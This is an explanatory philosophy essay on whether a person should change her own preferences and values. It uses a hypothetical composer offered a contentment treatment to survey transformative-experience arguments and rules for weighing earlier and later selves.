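# Self-modification that changes a person's own preferences and values

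## What it means to change one's own values

Self-modification is a deliberate change to one's own mind, by whatever means, that alters how one thinks, feels or chooses. People already do it with drugs and brain surgery, and some seek religious conversion in the hope that it will transform them. Many such changes raise only ordinary questions of risk and benefit. Changes to what a person wants or cares about are harder to evaluate, because she would use those same wants and concerns to decide whether the change was a good idea.

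Suppose a composer in her forties has spent six years on an opera. She sleeps badly, envies her rivals, and wants above all to write music that people will still play after she dies. A clinic offers her a treatment that would make her lastingly content and much less ambitious, without changing her ear or her technique. Nearly all the clinic's former patients say they are glad they had it, and hardly any ask for their old temperament back. The clinic is imaginary, but her difficulty in deciding does not depend on anything exotic about the treatment.

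### Preferences and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Liking X is therefore not a preference, because it involves no comparison. The claim that X is better no matter who is choosing is not one either, because it is not subjective. The composer may like the idea of contentment very much, but her choice depends on whether she likes it more than her current life, including opera.

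Decision theorists represent preferences with numbers called utilities, which are higher for outcomes a person wants more. When a choice's outcome is uncertain, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get the choice's expected utility. *Preference Change*, a 2023 introduction to the subject by Strohmaier and Messerli, gives the example of a university applicant who has a 40 per cent chance of getting in. Admission is worth 20 to her, wasted effort is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0.

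Expected utility of applying = (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × −10) = 8 − 6 = 2

Two is more than zero, so she should apply. New information could change the 0.4, but nothing in the calculation changes the 20 or the −10, which describe what she wants. Now suppose the composer trusts the clinic completely and knows exactly what the treatment will do. She has no probabilities left to estimate. Her only difficulty is that the treatment would replace her utilities.

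### Fundamental preferences, and preferences about preferences

Some preferences derive from others. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a person choosing between two lottery tickets. She is indifferent until she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and then she wants that one. Her new preference derives from her existing wish to win and her new belief about the ticket. A fundamental preference does not derive from other preferences together with beliefs about facts. A rough way to find one is to keep asking why the person wants something. The composer wants to finish the third act because she wants the opera staged, and she wants it staged because she wants her music to last. She has no further reason for wanting her music to last, so that preference counts as fundamental by this test.

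One could doubt that the chain of reasons behind a preference ever ends. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that an endless chain of preferences would not fit in a finite brain, and that a circular chain would have someone justify a career in philosophy by her love of thought and her love of thought by the career. Neither reply is a proof, but both are reasonable claims about real people. People also differ in which preferences are fundamental. One believer wants to do good, and obeys God because she thinks God commands the good; another wants to obey God, and does good for that reason. The two may behave identically for years, but if both lost the wish to obey God, the first would still want to do good, while the second would lose her reason to.

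People can also have preferences about which preferences to have, called higher-order preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated this in 1971 with examples of drug addicts. According to Pomona College course notes on his paper, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a desire. All three of Frankfurt's addicts crave the drug, but the unwilling addict wants to be rid of the craving, the willing addict is delighted to have it, and the "wanton" has never asked himself whether he wants it. Frankfurt also describes a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

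The composer's higher-order preferences could favor or oppose the treatment. She may be ashamed of her envy and wish she cared less about posterity, in which case the treatment would give her the motives she wants, as a cure would for the unwilling addict. Or she may be proud of her ambition, even when it keeps her awake at night.

Agreement between the two levels of desire is too easy to manufacture to be a good test of whether somebody should edit her own mind. A clinic could produce it in the unwilling addict by removing either his craving or his objection to the craving, and either procedure would leave him at peace with himself. The Pomona College notes include the question of whether it matters how the agreement comes about, for example if upbringing produced it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he would have craved it whatever he thought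 of the craving. He may be right about the addict's responsibility, but that is a separate question from whether somebody should change her own desires.

### What is not a change of values

Suppose the composer hears that the only company likely to stage her opera has gone bankrupt, and she drops the project. She has learned a fact, but she still wants to write lasting music and would resume work if another company called. New information can also change a preference without giving a reason for the change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses her taste for socializing after a letter tells her that someone she loves has died, though the death is no reason to dislike parties. If the new fact, combined with preferences she still has, would not justify the new preference, something more fundamental has changed.

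The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's fundamental tastes never change. On their account, a heroin addict has always wanted a commodity called euphoria. Consuming it makes future euphoria harder to produce, so he takes more and more heroin while his tastes stay the same. One could treat the composer likewise: she always wanted satisfaction, and the clinic provides it more easily than opera does. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a model with stable tastes can fit the behaviour without being true. Heroin acts on the nervous system, the physical basis of preferences, so it would be surprising if it changed none of them. They add that the hidden commodities and special assumptions can end up more complicated than the change of taste they were meant to avoid. The redescription also leaves out the composer's desire for her music to last whether or not she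 is around to feel satisfied about it.

Moods are harder to distinguish from changes of values. Blood sugar affects how people behave around food, and hormones affect sexual behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating such bodily changes as closely connected with changes in preference. If so, a composer who wants to burn the score after a bad rehearsal has different preferences that evening. A mood differs from a change of values because the old preferences return on their own, usually by the next morning. This difference is a matter of degree, and a mood that lasted ten years would be hard to tell from a change of values.

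In weakness of will, a person acts against their values without changing them. In *What Is It Like to Be an Addict*, the philosopher Flanagan describes how he wanted not to use, said so sincerely to himself, his family and his doctors, and still used "again and again". Something similar but milder happens in how people treat delay. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If this pattern holds, she will abandon her plan to wait for the second apple when day 50 arrives, even though she values apples as much as she did before.

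A change in ability also differs from a change in values. Arthritis could end the composer's career as a pianist, and a drug could let her work twelve hours without tiring. Either would change what she can achieve, and therefore many of her plans, but it need not change what she would choose if every option were open to her.

### Four kinds of modification

Cognitive enhancement aims to improve abilities such as memory, attention and speed of reasoning. In 2026 it exists mostly as stimulants such as caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil, which have modest effects on healthy people. Emotional redesign aims to change mood and temperament. Its present forms are crude and include antidepressants and, experimentally for severe depression, deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes in the brain. Doctors can often relieve suffering with these treatments, but they cannot set a patient's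 everyday cheerfulness to a chosen level.

Value editing aims directly at what a person wants or cares about. Nobody can yet pick a single value and rewrite it, and the closest existing methods are imprecise. Naltrexone, for example, reduces some drinkers' desire for alcohol. Psychedelics can have broader effects. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, laboratory studies that gave people these drugs have recorded personal transformations, meaning changes in core preferences, values or goals. The experimenters could not choose which values would change or in which direction.

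Uploading would mean copying a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer, where software tools could in principle alter it. No human upload exists. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and running a mind would require much more than a wiring diagram.

These labels describe what a modification is meant to change, but it can change other things too. The composer's clinic could advertise its treatment as emotional redesign because it sells contentment. If she no longer wants her music to last after the treatment, however, her values have changed as well.

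### The central problem

Call the composer before the treatment the earlier self and the composer after it the later self. The words mean the same person at two times and imply no theory of personal identity. The problem then has three steps:

1. The change alters the standard by which she judges how her life is going.
2. The later self judges the change by the new standard.
3. So the later self's approval may be a product of the change, in which case it is no independent check on it.

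A treatment can cause someone to approve of it and also deserve that approval, as when it lifts a depression that had made everything look worthless. But approval caused by the treatment is not independent evidence that the treatment was good. A clinic could report the same rate of satisfied patients whether it had improved their lives or only their opinion of their lives.

Nudges, small changes to the way a government or an employer presents options, are much gentler interventions with the same structure. They often aim to make people better off by their own judgment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that this criterion is ambiguous when people would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or when the nudge itself shapes their later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the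 same ambiguity in decisions about transformative experiences, which teach a person what she could not otherwise know and also change her core preferences. She might be happy whichever option she chose. The composer could easily be in that position. She would be glad of the treatment if she had it, but if she went without it and finished the opera, she might be just as glad that she had refused.

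### If preferences are only patterns of choice

All of this assumes that preferences are states of mind, which behaviourists deny. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, with no reference to anything mental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists have largely not gone that far, but Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, consider behaviourism still influential and the orthodoxy in some subfields. They argue mainly against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who in 2008 defended what they called "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer hold that two economic theories that imply the same choices have the same content.

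A strict behaviourist would find the composer's case less puzzling than it looks. Her choices fit one ranking before the treatment and another afterwards. She stops working at night, and she never returns to the clinic to have her ambition restored. On this view, she has no inner standard that the treatment could tamper with, so the first of the three steps refers to nothing and the worry about tainted approval does not arise.

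But the two rankings still conflict over whether she should have the treatment, and she still has to decide. The behaviourist also cannot draw distinctions that seem plainly real. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts may buy the same drug on the same days, and Flanagan's relapses would count as evidence that he preferred to use. People also have preferences about things they never choose, such as which lottery prize they win or whether anyone plays their music in two hundred years.

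Dietrich and List argue that behaviourists confuse evidence with what it is evidence of. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be evidence of preferences without being all there is to them. Their other main argument is that scientists provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories need, and that the best theories of decision need preferences. This is less likely to persuade a convinced opponent, who can use the theory as a tool without taking its vocabulary literally. The first argument, together with the case of the addicts, seems enough to justify treating preferences as real states of mind.

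The behaviourist is still right that nobody can inspect a value directly. Any finding that a treatment did or did not change someone's values rests on what the person says and does, and anything they say after the treatment comes from the later self.

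## Choosing an experience whose value cannot be known in advance

The composer could learn exactly what the clinic's treatment does to mood and ambition and still not know what it would be like to live with the result. She has had contented weeks, but she has never spent a year without caring whether anyone plays her music. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of ignorance using more familiar examples, such as having a child, emigrating or changing religion.

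### Big decisions

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Decision theory offers little help to someone taking one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets, who has no reason to prefer any of them and simply picks one. Ullmann-Margalit thought it also fails people facing the biggest personal decisions, a subject she returned to in *Big Decisions* (2006).

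She called the central kind of big decision "opting" and gave it four features:

- The choice will probably cause an abrupt change in the person's beliefs and desires.
- She cannot go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows all this, and knows that she has a real choice.
- The option she turns down stays in her mind, and may become a yardstick for how her life has gone.

Edward VIII may have opted when he gave up the throne for the woman he loved. People who convert also know their lives are about to change, but they feel they have no choice and afterwards regard their old lives as wrong. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to help their careers, so Ullmann-Margalit doesn't count them as converts in this sense. A person who drifts makes one small decision after another without noticing that they add up to a big one, as many drug addicts do. The composer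 would be opting if she signed the clinic's consent form. She would be drifting if she took a mild sedative for a bad week, then for a bad month, and realized two years later that she had not opened the score.

On the usual account, a person chooses rationally if she picks the best way of satisfying her desires, given her beliefs. Opting changes both in ways she cannot foresee, but she must choose using only her present ones. Ullmann-Margalit left open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but she thought it sensible to take small, reversible steps where possible. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before moving there permanently. The composer could ask for a month's trial of the treatment, although that might be long enough to change her view of what counts as a good result.

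Ullmann-Margalit had also heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He had a child, became boring just as he had predicted, and was happy. His difficulty was deciding whether to follow the preferences he had before the child or the ones he would have afterward. The best-known argument in this field concerns people who cannot foresee as much as he did.

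### Paul's argument

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, opens with an offer to become a vampire, but its main example is becoming a parent. A transformative experience brings both new knowledge and new core preferences, though one can come without the other. Tasting durian for the first time teaches someone what it tastes like but probably won't change what she wants from life.

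Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, set out Paul's argument as a series of premises. With the step about utilities made explicit, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the experience, a person cannot know what it would be like for her.
2. What it would be like is central to how much she values the outcome.
3. So she cannot give the outcome a utility.
4. Without that utility, she cannot work out the option's expected utility or rank it against the alternatives.
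5. So she cannot choose rationally in the standard way.

In the case of the university applicant, it is as if someone had rubbed out the 20 that stood for admission:

Expected utility of applying = (0.4 × ?) + (0.6 × −10) = ?

Better information about her chances would not help, because even if she were certain to get in, the calculation would still be missing a value. According to Paul, she also cannot ignore the missing value and rely on whatever else she knows, because it might be high or low enough to outweigh everything else.

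Paul also thinks people should find such values by imagining living each outcome and judging what that would be like. According to Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey that shares the title of Paul's book, Paul thinks this makes a choice authentic, meaning that the person makes it from her own point of view. Her conclusion is therefore limited to this way of choosing. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her as denying that it is always impossible to choose rationally to have a child. She thinks people cannot do so by imagining life with the child and putting a value on what they have imagined.

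Decision theory itself does not require a preference to be based on knowledge of the options. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, imagines someone who prefers one of two new ice-cream flavours with no idea what is in it. A decision theorist would not object to her acting on that preference. Most people would want her to find out more first, and Friedman has some sympathy with Paul here. But the problem then comes from Paul's extra requirements about where preferences should come from, and those requirements need their own defence.

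### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether one wants to discover what the experience is like. A person who has never eaten durian cannot compare the pleasure of eating it with the pleasure of not eating it, but she can ask whether she wants to know how it tastes. Paul proposes that prospective parents likewise ask whether they want to find out what parenthood is like and who they would become, whether or not they would enjoy it. She calls the value of such a discovery revelatory.

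Few philosophers have accepted this. Villiger collects several objections. The most damaging is that Paul has to say what kind of value discovery has. If that value depends on what the discovery is like, the person cannot know it beforehand, and if it doesn't, it is one more consideration that the unknown experience might outweigh. Curiosity also doesn't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives, since both would teach her something.

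The proposal also fits badly with Paul's account of authentic choice. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, quote her definition, under which authentic choosers know their options from having experienced or imagined them. They also point out that someone who chooses for the sake of discovery does not need to imagine the outcome. Paul could answer that adults have discovered many things and know what discovery is like in general. But she would then be reasoning from similar experiences, and if that is good enough for discovery, prospective parents can reasonably ask why it isn't good enough for parenthood.

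Discovery seems an especially poor reason for the composer to accept the treatment. She would learn what it is like not to care about posterity, but she would learn as much from a treatment that made her cruel. She might also no longer be curious by the time she made the discovery.

### Imagining an unfamiliar life

Paul may also overestimate how unfamiliar these experiences are. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) writes that she knew a good deal about parenthood before she had a child. She sometimes feels like a parent towards her sister, who is seven years younger, and she had loved a close friend's baby. Loving her own child felt much as she had imagined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Paul has replied that Harman may have had the relevant experience earlier, in which case becoming a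 parent did not transform her in this way. With this reply, Paul's argument still holds but applies to fewer people. The argument remains strong for someone born deaf who is deciding whether to gain hearing, because she may have nothing similar to reason from.

Friedman adds that people usually lack only the knowledge of exactly how a new experience will feel. Someone who has never encountered a shark can rationally prefer not to be mauled by one, and Paul seems to agree. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that this person would find the attack ecstatic. The evidence about parenthood is more mixed, but decision theorists use probabilities to handle mixed evidence.

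Mathony and Messerli tested whether people are worse at predicting how they will feel after transformative experiences than after ordinary ones. Psychologists often study such predictions by asking some people how happy they expect to be after an event and asking others how happy they are once it has happened. Mathony and Messerli selected 48 eligible studies from an earlier review. Four, with 926 participants, concerned transformative experiences, and 44, with 4,104 participants, concerned ordinary ones. The average error was 0.706 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of answers) for transformative experiences and 0.697 for ordinary ones. They conclude that if happiness ratings are a fair measure of what Paul means by value, her main argument is mistaken.

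This is useful evidence against the claim that transformative experiences are uniquely hard to predict, but four studies cover only a few kinds of life event. Most studies in this field also compare one group's forecasts with another group's reports, and a group could predict its average happiness perfectly even if every member were wrong about herself. Errors of 0.7 standard deviations are also fairly large. If people are about as bad at predicting ordinary events, they have reason to consult something besides their imagination in both cases.

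### Asking people who have done it

A person could instead ask other people. Harman describes a box that many people have opened. They all say it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected. They are all glad they opened it, and they seem to be leading more fulfilling lives. Another box has left everyone who opened it miserable. A person could sensibly open the first box and leave the second shut without any idea what either experience is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make the same point with a box that everyone enjoys looking into and nobody can describe. If they and Harman are right, step 3 of Paul's argument does not follow from the steps before it, because a person can estimate an outcome's value without knowing what it would be like.

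Richard Pettigrew shows how to include such evidence in the calculation. He treats a person's unknown utility like any other unknown fact and assigns probabilities to its possible values. Suppose a woman learns that, among parents who resemble her, 40 per cent value parenthood at 2 and 60 per cent value it at 4.

Expected utility of having a child = (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 4) = 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2

She should have a child if she values remaining childless at 3, but not if she values it at 3.5. She can decide without knowing which group of parents she would join, just as the university applicant can decide without knowing whether she will get in.

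Paul doubts that people can tell which parents they resemble in the ways that matter. The philosopher Sarah Moss has a similar worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. If half of all mothers call the experience miraculous but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do, then a woman who plans to decline one should not put her own chance of a miraculous experience at half. The same problem could arise in Pettigrew's calculation. If only 10 per cent of people like her would value parenthood at 4 and the rest would value it at 2, the expected utility falls from 3.2 to 2.2, and she should remain childless. But if she thinks each estimate equally likely to apply to her, she can average them to get 2.7. This may be a poor estimate, but as Harman says of prospective parents with incomplete information, a person can choose rationally on the evidence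 she has and still turn out to be wrong.

The numbers also have to mean the same thing for different people. One parent's 4 may be another's 3, and parents may use the scale differently after having children. Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching the scales, but whether any such method works is still unsettled. He separately addresses the problem of whose utilities should count when preferences change.

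Paul also replies that someone who relies on testimony is not choosing authentically. This is hard to accept. Patients often choose an operation because most people who had it recovered well, and they do not usually feel that someone else made the decision. Friedman asks why a strong desire for a child would be any less one's own if it came from reading the data. Having a child only because a survey recommended it may be odd, but a person can use a survey to find out how to get something she already wants.

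### Values other than how a life feels

Paul's argument also depends on the claim that what an outcome would be like is central to its value. She accepts that the argument doesn't apply to a king who has a child only because he needs an heir. Several critics think ordinary people are more like the king than she allows. Villiger lists Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson among those who argue that considerations other than how life feels can often decide such a choice, except for "texture fetishists". A prospective parent may care about giving someone a life, or about whether she can afford to. The composer can estimate how the treatment would affect her chances of finishing the opera without knowing what contentment would feel like.

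Reuter and Messerli work out when such considerations are enough. In their example, Mary gives each consideration a weight, and the weights add up to 1. She then scores how far each consideration favours having a child and how far it favours not having one, and these two scores also add up to 1.

| Consideration | Weight | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| What her partner wants | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
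| Cost | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it would be like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |

Leaving out the unknown scores, the totals are:

Having a child = (0.40 × 1) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.575

Not having a child = (0.40 × 0) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.175

In the worst case, parenthood would be so unpleasant for her that remaining childless would receive all of the missing 0.25. Remaining childless would then score 0.425, still less than parenthood's 0.575. So Mary can rank her options without knowing what parenthood would be like. If her partner had no preference, the known totals would be equal and the ranking would depend on the unknown scores. If she gave at least half the weight to what parenthood would be like, nothing else she knew could guarantee that one option was better.

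This repair works only if Mary can set a limit in advance on how much the experience could matter. Paul thinks it might matter far more than she expects. In *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021), Villiger argues that people always know at least the general shape of the range of possible utilities, though he sides with Paul in later work. The 2021 claim seems right for parenthood, since people can observe many parents and few of them are in a state that others can't understand. It is less obvious for a modification unlike anything people have experienced.

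Reuter and Messerli also studied the weights people actually use, and found that what an outcome would be like often played only a minor part. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) replied with experiments in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* develops a related criticism, that people often give more weight to things they can know. Someone buying a used car may pay most attention to the mileage because it is printed in the advertisement, even though she cares more about whether the engine will fail. Prospective parents may likewise concentrate on money because they can count it. If so, the weights people report are weak evidence of what matters most to them. The arithmetic is still correct for anyone who would keep the same weights after thinking about this bias.

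Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that either Paul or Ullmann-Margalit has found a real problem for ordinary accounts of rational choice. In their examples, something that happens after the choice changes the person. Chang is more interested in cases where making the choice itself changes the person, such as a Hollywood plastic surgeon's decision to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone. She argues that a person can create new reasons to pursue something by committing to it. The composer could change herself this way by committing to a quieter life, but the clinic's treatment would work whether or not she committed to anything.

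### When nobody has gone first

Ullmann-Margalit noted in *Big Decisions* that marriage is common in the world even though it is rare in any one person's life. Someone considering marriage can therefore ask many people who have tried it. The first person to receive a new kind of emotional redesign or value editing would have nobody to ask. She might learn something from people who have taken antidepressants, but less if the new treatment gave her a desire that no human had ever had.

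To use Pettigrew's calculation, she would have to guess the utilities as well as the probabilities. Suppose she started with the figures for parenthood, then added a one in ten chance of an outcome with a utility of −10 and reduced the other chances in proportion. The expected utility would fall from 3.2 to 1.88. She would have no records from which to judge whether one in ten was far too high or far too low.

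Later patients could ask earlier ones about the treatment, but it would have changed the people who answered. Harman's boxes are informative partly because the people who opened them still seem to mind the same things as before. The clinic's former patients may not, so the composer might learn more by asking what they have stopped doing since the treatment than whether they are glad they had it.

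## Whose preferences should decide: the earlier self or the later one

Suppose the composer has overcome the problem of unknown utilities. She has questioned and observed so many former patients that she knows how her life would go after the treatment and how she would feel about it. With her present values, she rates life without the treatment at 8 and life with it at 3. With the new values she would have after the treatment, she would rate the treated life at 9. Even with all this information, she still has to decide whether the 3 or the 9 should count.

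Philosophers have defended four ways for a person to decide whether to change her own preferences. She could go by her present preferences, by her preferences about which preferences to have, by how she would rate each life while living it, or by an average of the ratings of her past, present and future selves.

### Present preferences alone

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks the answer is easy. As Strohmaier and Messerli report, he holds that a person should maximize expected utility using her current beliefs and utilities, whatever utilities she may have later. On this view, the composer compares 8 with 3 and refuses the treatment.

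Deciding by present preferences is less short-sighted than it sounds, because they can include concern for later ones. A man who expects to want to retire and go fishing may start saving for it now. If he also added his future preferences when deciding, he would count them twice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, who can pay £50 into his pension scheme now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. Erik would love the rides today but probably not at ninety. He can sensibly decline based on his present preferences, because he wants thrills only while he enjoys them.

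Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, distinguishes desires we want fulfilled only if we still have them from personal ideals, which we want fulfilled even if we no longer hold them. For example, he wants to be honest in the future even if he has become dishonest by then and no longer cares. The composer's wish to write lasting music is also an ideal, so learning that she would stop minding doesn't weaken her objection to the treatment. The prospect that she would stop minding may even be her main objection.

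The trouble with Isaacs's rule is that a later self counts only as much as the earlier self happens to care about her. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a man who resents his future wish to go fishing and saves less so that he won't be able to afford it. By Isaacs's rule, he may be rational. The rule also protects whatever values a person has when she chooses, however she came by them. If the clinic treated the composer by mistake one night and offered to reverse the treatment in the morning, then under the rule she should turn the offer down if she now preferred her new life to her old one.

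### Preferences about preferences

Ullmann-Margalit left open whether anyone can make such choices reasonably, but she suggested that people ask which preferences they would prefer to have. This works well for Pettigrew's character Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. He doesn't want to give up his seriousness, but he would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would change him this way, so his higher-order preference gives him a good reason to see more of her.

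For the composer, the answer depends on whether she is ashamed of her ambition or proud of it. Her ratings of 8 and 3 may already reflect those feelings, in which case it is unclear why they should also settle the question. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that higher-order preferences have any special authority. A woman could want to be the sort of person who wants children, have a child for that reason, and be miserable.

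Higher-order preferences can also change. The composer may be proud of her ambition now and equally proud of her calm after the treatment. She would then have to choose between two higher-order preferences, and Pettigrew concludes that this approach only moves the original problem up a level.

### How each life seems to the person living it

Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) describes a man deciding whether to marry, who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he doesn't. In a later paper, Bykvist explains why. As a husband, the man would acquire perfectionist ideas about marriage that his own marriage would fall short of. As a bachelor, he would have lower standards and think marriage looked rather nice.

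Bykvist's rule is that what counts is how a person feels about a life when he is actually leading it. How he would have felt about a life he never leads is irrelevant. He represents such conflicts with grids of numbers, in which a positive number means that the person favours a life and a negative number means that he disfavours it. With labels added for the marriage case, one of them is:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
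|---|---|---|
| If he marries | −2 | 0 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 6 |

The rule compares his rating of marriage as a husband, −2, with his rating of single life as a bachelor, 6, so he should stay single. He will always wish he had married, but he would have disliked being married.

The composer's case is closer to another of Bykvist's examples, in which a philosopher can teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and would come to prefer whichever life he chose. By Bykvist's rule, the composer compares 9 with 8 and accepts the treatment. Her present rating of 3 for the treated life does not count, because she would never live that life with her present values.

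The rule can produce odd results. Suppose the man in the table would rate marriage 0 and single life −2 if he married, and the bottom row stayed the same. He would then prefer marriage whether or not he married, and many people would conclude that marriage is better for him. Bykvist disagrees, because the man would favour his single life while living it but feel only neutral about his marriage. Bykvist's conclusion is hard to accept if marriage simply makes the man a harsher judge of everything. Conversely, the treatment might score 9 because it makes the composer easy to please.

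### Caring about years one will live as someone else

One could also ask whether an earlier self's opinion of later years should count at all. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, discusses this using Thomas Nagel's example of a person who prefers adventure when young and quiet when old. She has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, and rates them as follows:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
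|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

In one example, a young person rates her youth at 10 and her old age at −5. When she is old, she rates her youth at −3 and her old age at 7. In a 2022 paper, Bykvist counts only the 10 and the 7, so that each period gets its rating from the self who lives through it. Moreno argues that this confuses how well off she is at a particular time with how good a period is for her. In Moreno's view, the first is the sum of all the attitudes she has at that time, which gives 10 − 5 = 5 in youth and −3 + 7 = 4 in old age. The second is the sum of all her attitudes to that period, which gives 10 − 3 = 7 for her youth and −5 + 7 = 2 for her old age. Both methods give a lifetime total of 9.

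Moreno also explains why people are tempted to ignore the −5 and the −3. A young woman who loves grapes may give a low rating to a life without them, but only because she would mind going without them now. She doesn't care whether she will eat grapes at eighty, when she will no longer like them. If she did care now about what happens when she is eighty, Moreno thinks it would be arbitrary to ignore that preference. The composer does care in this way and wants to produce music in her later years, whatever she thinks of music by then.

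Bykvist has a good counterexample to adding up attitudes like this. Suppose a young woman rates her present −2 and her future 2, and in old age rates her youth −4 and her present 4. By Moreno's method she is equally well off at both times, since each pair adds up to zero, but her life seems to have improved. Moreno replies that old age is the better period for her, by 6 to −6 when both selves' ratings of each period are added, and that regret about the past makes a life less satisfying. That may be so, but an old woman who enjoys her days seems better off than a young one who only looks forward to enjoying them. It seems more plausible that an earlier self's wishes about later years count for something, but for less than the wishes of the self who lives through them.

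### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision. Each self rates an outcome, and the outcome's overall utility is a weighted average of the ratings. The composer's self before the treatment has weight w, and her self afterwards has weight 1 − w. If she refuses, she keeps her present values, so both selves rate the untreated life 8.

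Untreated life = 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Treated life = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

The treated life ranks higher only if w is less than one sixth. The calculation gives the same answer as Isaacs's rule when w is 1 and as Bykvist's when w is 0.

Pettigrew excludes the ratings of selves who would exist only if the person chose differently, so the sum leaves out the treated composer's opinion of the untreated life. This makes a large difference. If she rated the untreated life 2 and that rating counted, the untreated life would score 8w + 2(1 − w), and the composer should accept the treatment whenever w was below seven twelfths.

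The decision then depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks rationality requires little more than that the weights add up to one, but he argues that some weights are more reasonable than others. In his view, a person owes something to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit her. A future self should also get more weight the more memories, beliefs and values she shares with the present one. For example, someone who despises money but studies business because he expects to care about money later would feel alienated from his own choice.

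These considerations count against the treatment. Afterward, the composer would remember the opera but not care about it, and to accept the treatment she would have to give her later self more than five times as much weight as her earlier one. Weighting every year equally might not give her later self that much. If she has had her present values for 20 years and has 40 years left, w is one third and the treated life scores 7, which is too low to justify the treatment. If she counts only the six years she has spent on the opera, w is 6/46, or about 0.13, and the treated life scores about 8.2, which is high enough.

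Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) criticizes Pettigrew's theory for leaving so much open. His character Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. (The case is a milder version of Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who tries to bind his older self.) Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, since he is closer to his present values than to his future ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit her money to the portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but then the decision depends mostly on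 how the weights are chosen, and the theory offers little help with that.

### Whether 9 is more than 8

Bykvist's and Pettigrew's rules both compare the two selves' numbers, which raises the same difficulty as comparing one parent's ratings with another's. Utilities have no fixed scale, just as temperatures can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all the treated composer's utilities would not change the preferences they describe, but the treated life would then score 3w + 18(1 − w), and she should accept the treatment if w was below two thirds. And if she became so easy to please that her 9 meant what a 7 means to her now, Bykvist's rule would favour refusing. Isaacs's rule has the advantage of using only one self's scale.

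Pettigrew thinks the problem is easier within one life than between different people, because a person's later self has more insight into her earlier mind than even her close friends do. He considers several ways of matching the scales, some of which hold fixed the value of certain outcomes or the difference in value between them. If the treatment didn't change how much a broken leg would bother the composer, for example, she could use that to set the unit. But a treatment that made her lastingly content might make everything bother her less, including the leg. Memory is also a poor guide to past utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that mothers remember that childbirth hurt but often can't remember how the pain felt.

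Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, goes further, concluding that when a decision will change a person's standards of a good life, the options may not be comparable, and she may have no reason to choose either. This seems too strong as a general claim. If the treatment left patients in constant terror, the composer could be sure that she would be worse off on any sensible way of matching the scales. But nobody could match them precisely enough to rely on the difference between 9 and 8.

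### The pill that makes a person love anything

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, calls a life most prudent if everything the person did was the best way to reconcile and fulfill what he wanted at every stage of his life. A pill that made someone love whatever happened would satisfy a great many future desires with very little effort. If future preferences count, it is hard to see why people shouldn't take it.

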